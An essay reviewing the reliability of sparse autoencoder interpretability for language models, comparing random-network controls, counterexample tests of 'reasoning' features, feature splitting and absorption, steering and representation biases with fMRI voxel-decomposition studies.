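In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond, because they had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods have a similar weakness, since many of them find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing.

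Heap and colleagues tested this on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for these judgments were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones. They fell to near chance only in a control that used the trained model but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

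The random networks' features were simpler. Most responded to only one or a few words, whereas the trained models' features responded to more varied words in later layers. The researchers suggest that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and that a random network may preserve this sparsity.

So the salmon comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders. A dead fish has no information about the pictures, but a random network still carries information about its input, and the autoencoder may describe that information correctly. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned the feature in training. The food study faced the same issue, because critics could ask whether the photographs had created the component. Its controls gave clearer results than those for autoencoders, perhaps because the simple features of a photograph are harder to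 name than features for single words.

Recurrence was a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some descriptions still scored highly. Using both tests therefore catches errors that description scores alone would miss.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The second version scored nearly as well as a normal autoencoder on descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and matched or beat it at editing facts.

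The restriction is less severe than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions usually have cosines of around 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The version with fully fixed directions did worse in most respects. It explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing instead of 0.72 to 0.74. It matched the normal autoencoder at predicting a concept from one feature, which suggests that success on this test depends mostly on having a lot of features to choose from.

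Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. It used 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders recovered were nearly all among the most common. In a simpler setting where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered three of the 3,200.

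Marvi and colleagues also used known components to check their factorization, and it did well, but they had 20 components rather than the thousands in a sparse autoencoder. We can infer much less about the components from a good fit when there are thousands of them.

### Testing a label with counterexamples

The strongest tests of the music and food labels used stimuli that separated the proposed category from the properties that usually accompany it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on features that seemed to represent reasoning.

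They began with the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then took a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, though these figures include some fairly small effects.

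A language model then searched for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed. For each feature, it wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. None of the 248 still qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook.

A simple calculation shows why an autoencoder might be biased toward such phrases. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue of size 1, plus other activity of total size 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, about 0.1 in each. If each direction has its own feature, the standard objective shrinks every activation by λ/2 and sets any below that to zero. With λ at 0.4, the cue's activation is 0.8 and almost all the other activity is lost. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

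Something similar could have happened with food. Foods vary much more in appearance than plates and tables do, so a sparse method might pick out the setting rather than the food itself. That would fit the finding that the NSD component showed no preference for food cutouts, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The score of zero out of 248 came from a test in which the language model had up to ten rounds to find three exceptions of each kind, and I doubt that many brain components would pass it. Even the face cluster responded to animals with large faces. The brain studies instead compared average responses to sets of stimuli chosen in advance, which shows how far a label holds as well as whether it ever fails. Ma and colleagues had also picked their features by comparing two kinds of text, much as a functional localizer compares two kinds of picture, so their result is stronger evidence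 against labelling features this way than against autoencoders themselves.

### When a feature splits

Electrode recordings showed that the fMRI music component had combined a response to music in general with one to song. Autoencoder features also split when researchers train a larger autoencoder, but for a different reason. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a larger autoencoder replaced a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, with separate features for its digits, letters and other characters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally describes the inputs that activate the broad feature as roughly the union of those that activate the narrow ones, with little overlap.

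The electrodes provided new measurements, whereas a larger autoencoder only has more features with which to describe the same activity. The closer parallel in brain research is Lashkari's clustering, where increasing the number of clusters from ten to 25 split some familiar ones into near-duplicates.

The sparsity penalty alone can stop a general feature from responding to some of the cases it should cover. Suppose that a network represents a comma as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "punctuation" and "comma". An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activity with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature incurs a smaller penalty, so the general feature ends up responding to all punctuation except commas.

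Researchers call such a gap feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose mention a known case where a feature for words starting with L may not respond to "lion" because a more specific feature responds instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that have separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole.

The penalty can also push the other way. *HiPACE* (2026) considers k related concepts that are active together, such as several kinds of fruit, and calculates when one shared direction becomes cheaper than k separate features. The switch happens at

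λ = α²k / (k − 1)

where α measures how far each concept differs from the shared direction. The formula follows if separate features cost kλ, while the shared one costs λ plus an error of α²k. For three concepts with α at 0.5, the autoencoder would lose the distinctions once λ exceeded 0.375.

Neither outcome is strong evidence of how the network organizes its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that this kind of method necessarily splits hierarchies, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks them. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to measuring sparsity separately for each input, and reports that rewarding consistency between inputs reduces both splitting and absorption.

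*Tree SAE* also warns about composition, where an autoencoder learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". In principle, a sparse method could build a song component from speech and music responses in the same way. The best reason to think this did not happen is that some electrodes responded more strongly to song than to other sounds in the raw recordings.

### Changing a feature

Researchers can change a feature in a network, put the result back and see how the output changes, which was not possible in the voxel studies. Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test that replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

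An editing test gives stronger evidence than a description because it shows that the change affects behaviour. It doesn't show that the autoencoder found the network's own units, since directions kept near random values passed about as well. A large enough set of directions can probably be combined to produce many useful edits.

The size of an intervention matters too. Ma and colleagues strengthened three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the steering results as minimal changes or losses, but the largest drop was 24.3 percentage points. That drop could mean that the feature matters for reasoning, or only that strong steering disrupts the model.

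*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a feature that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI without personal feelings. Steering strongly with this feature made the model write in a contemplative style instead. The paper concludes that the feature's label described only part of its range. But only 12 of the 96 texts at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the contemplative style may come from steering disrupting the model's ability to write normally.

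Removing a feature can make it appear to do nothing even if it normally matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several routes to the same answer, any of which is enough, and the output may not change if another route takes over.

### Strong signals and important ones

All these tests apply to features that a method has already found. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a method may never find some important ones. It describes a small network trained to make two yes-or-no judgments about each input. One was easy because it could be made from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other required a complicated nonlinear rule. The network learned both perfectly.

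The easy and hard features had the same role in the network's output, but the easy one accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. The main principal components separated inputs by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

Networks learn easy features first, which partly explains the gap. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed it. A network can also represent a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one, and can spread it over several of them, so no single pattern carries much variance.

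Lampinen and colleagues direct their warning at both neuroscience and machine learning, and name PCA, regression and RSA as methods at risk. They don't discuss voxel decomposition or sparse autoencoders, but the warning should apply to both, since both are judged largely by how much variance they explain. The six auditory components explained over 80% of the repeatable variance but did not capture song selectivity. When Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, the autoencoders explained most of the variance but missed most of the features.

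Weak signals are harder to detect in fMRI than in a neural network, because a component that explains 5% of the variance in fMRI data can disappear into noise. A network's activity can be recorded exactly and as often as needed, so measurement noise doesn't hide a faint feature, though a sparse autoencoder may still miss it.

Interventions don't solve this problem, because researchers choose what to change using the same methods that missed the feature. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour instead. In their small network, researchers would easily see that the easy feature can't account for half of the answers, and would know to keep looking. But nobody has a complete list of the behaviour to be explained for a language model or a person.
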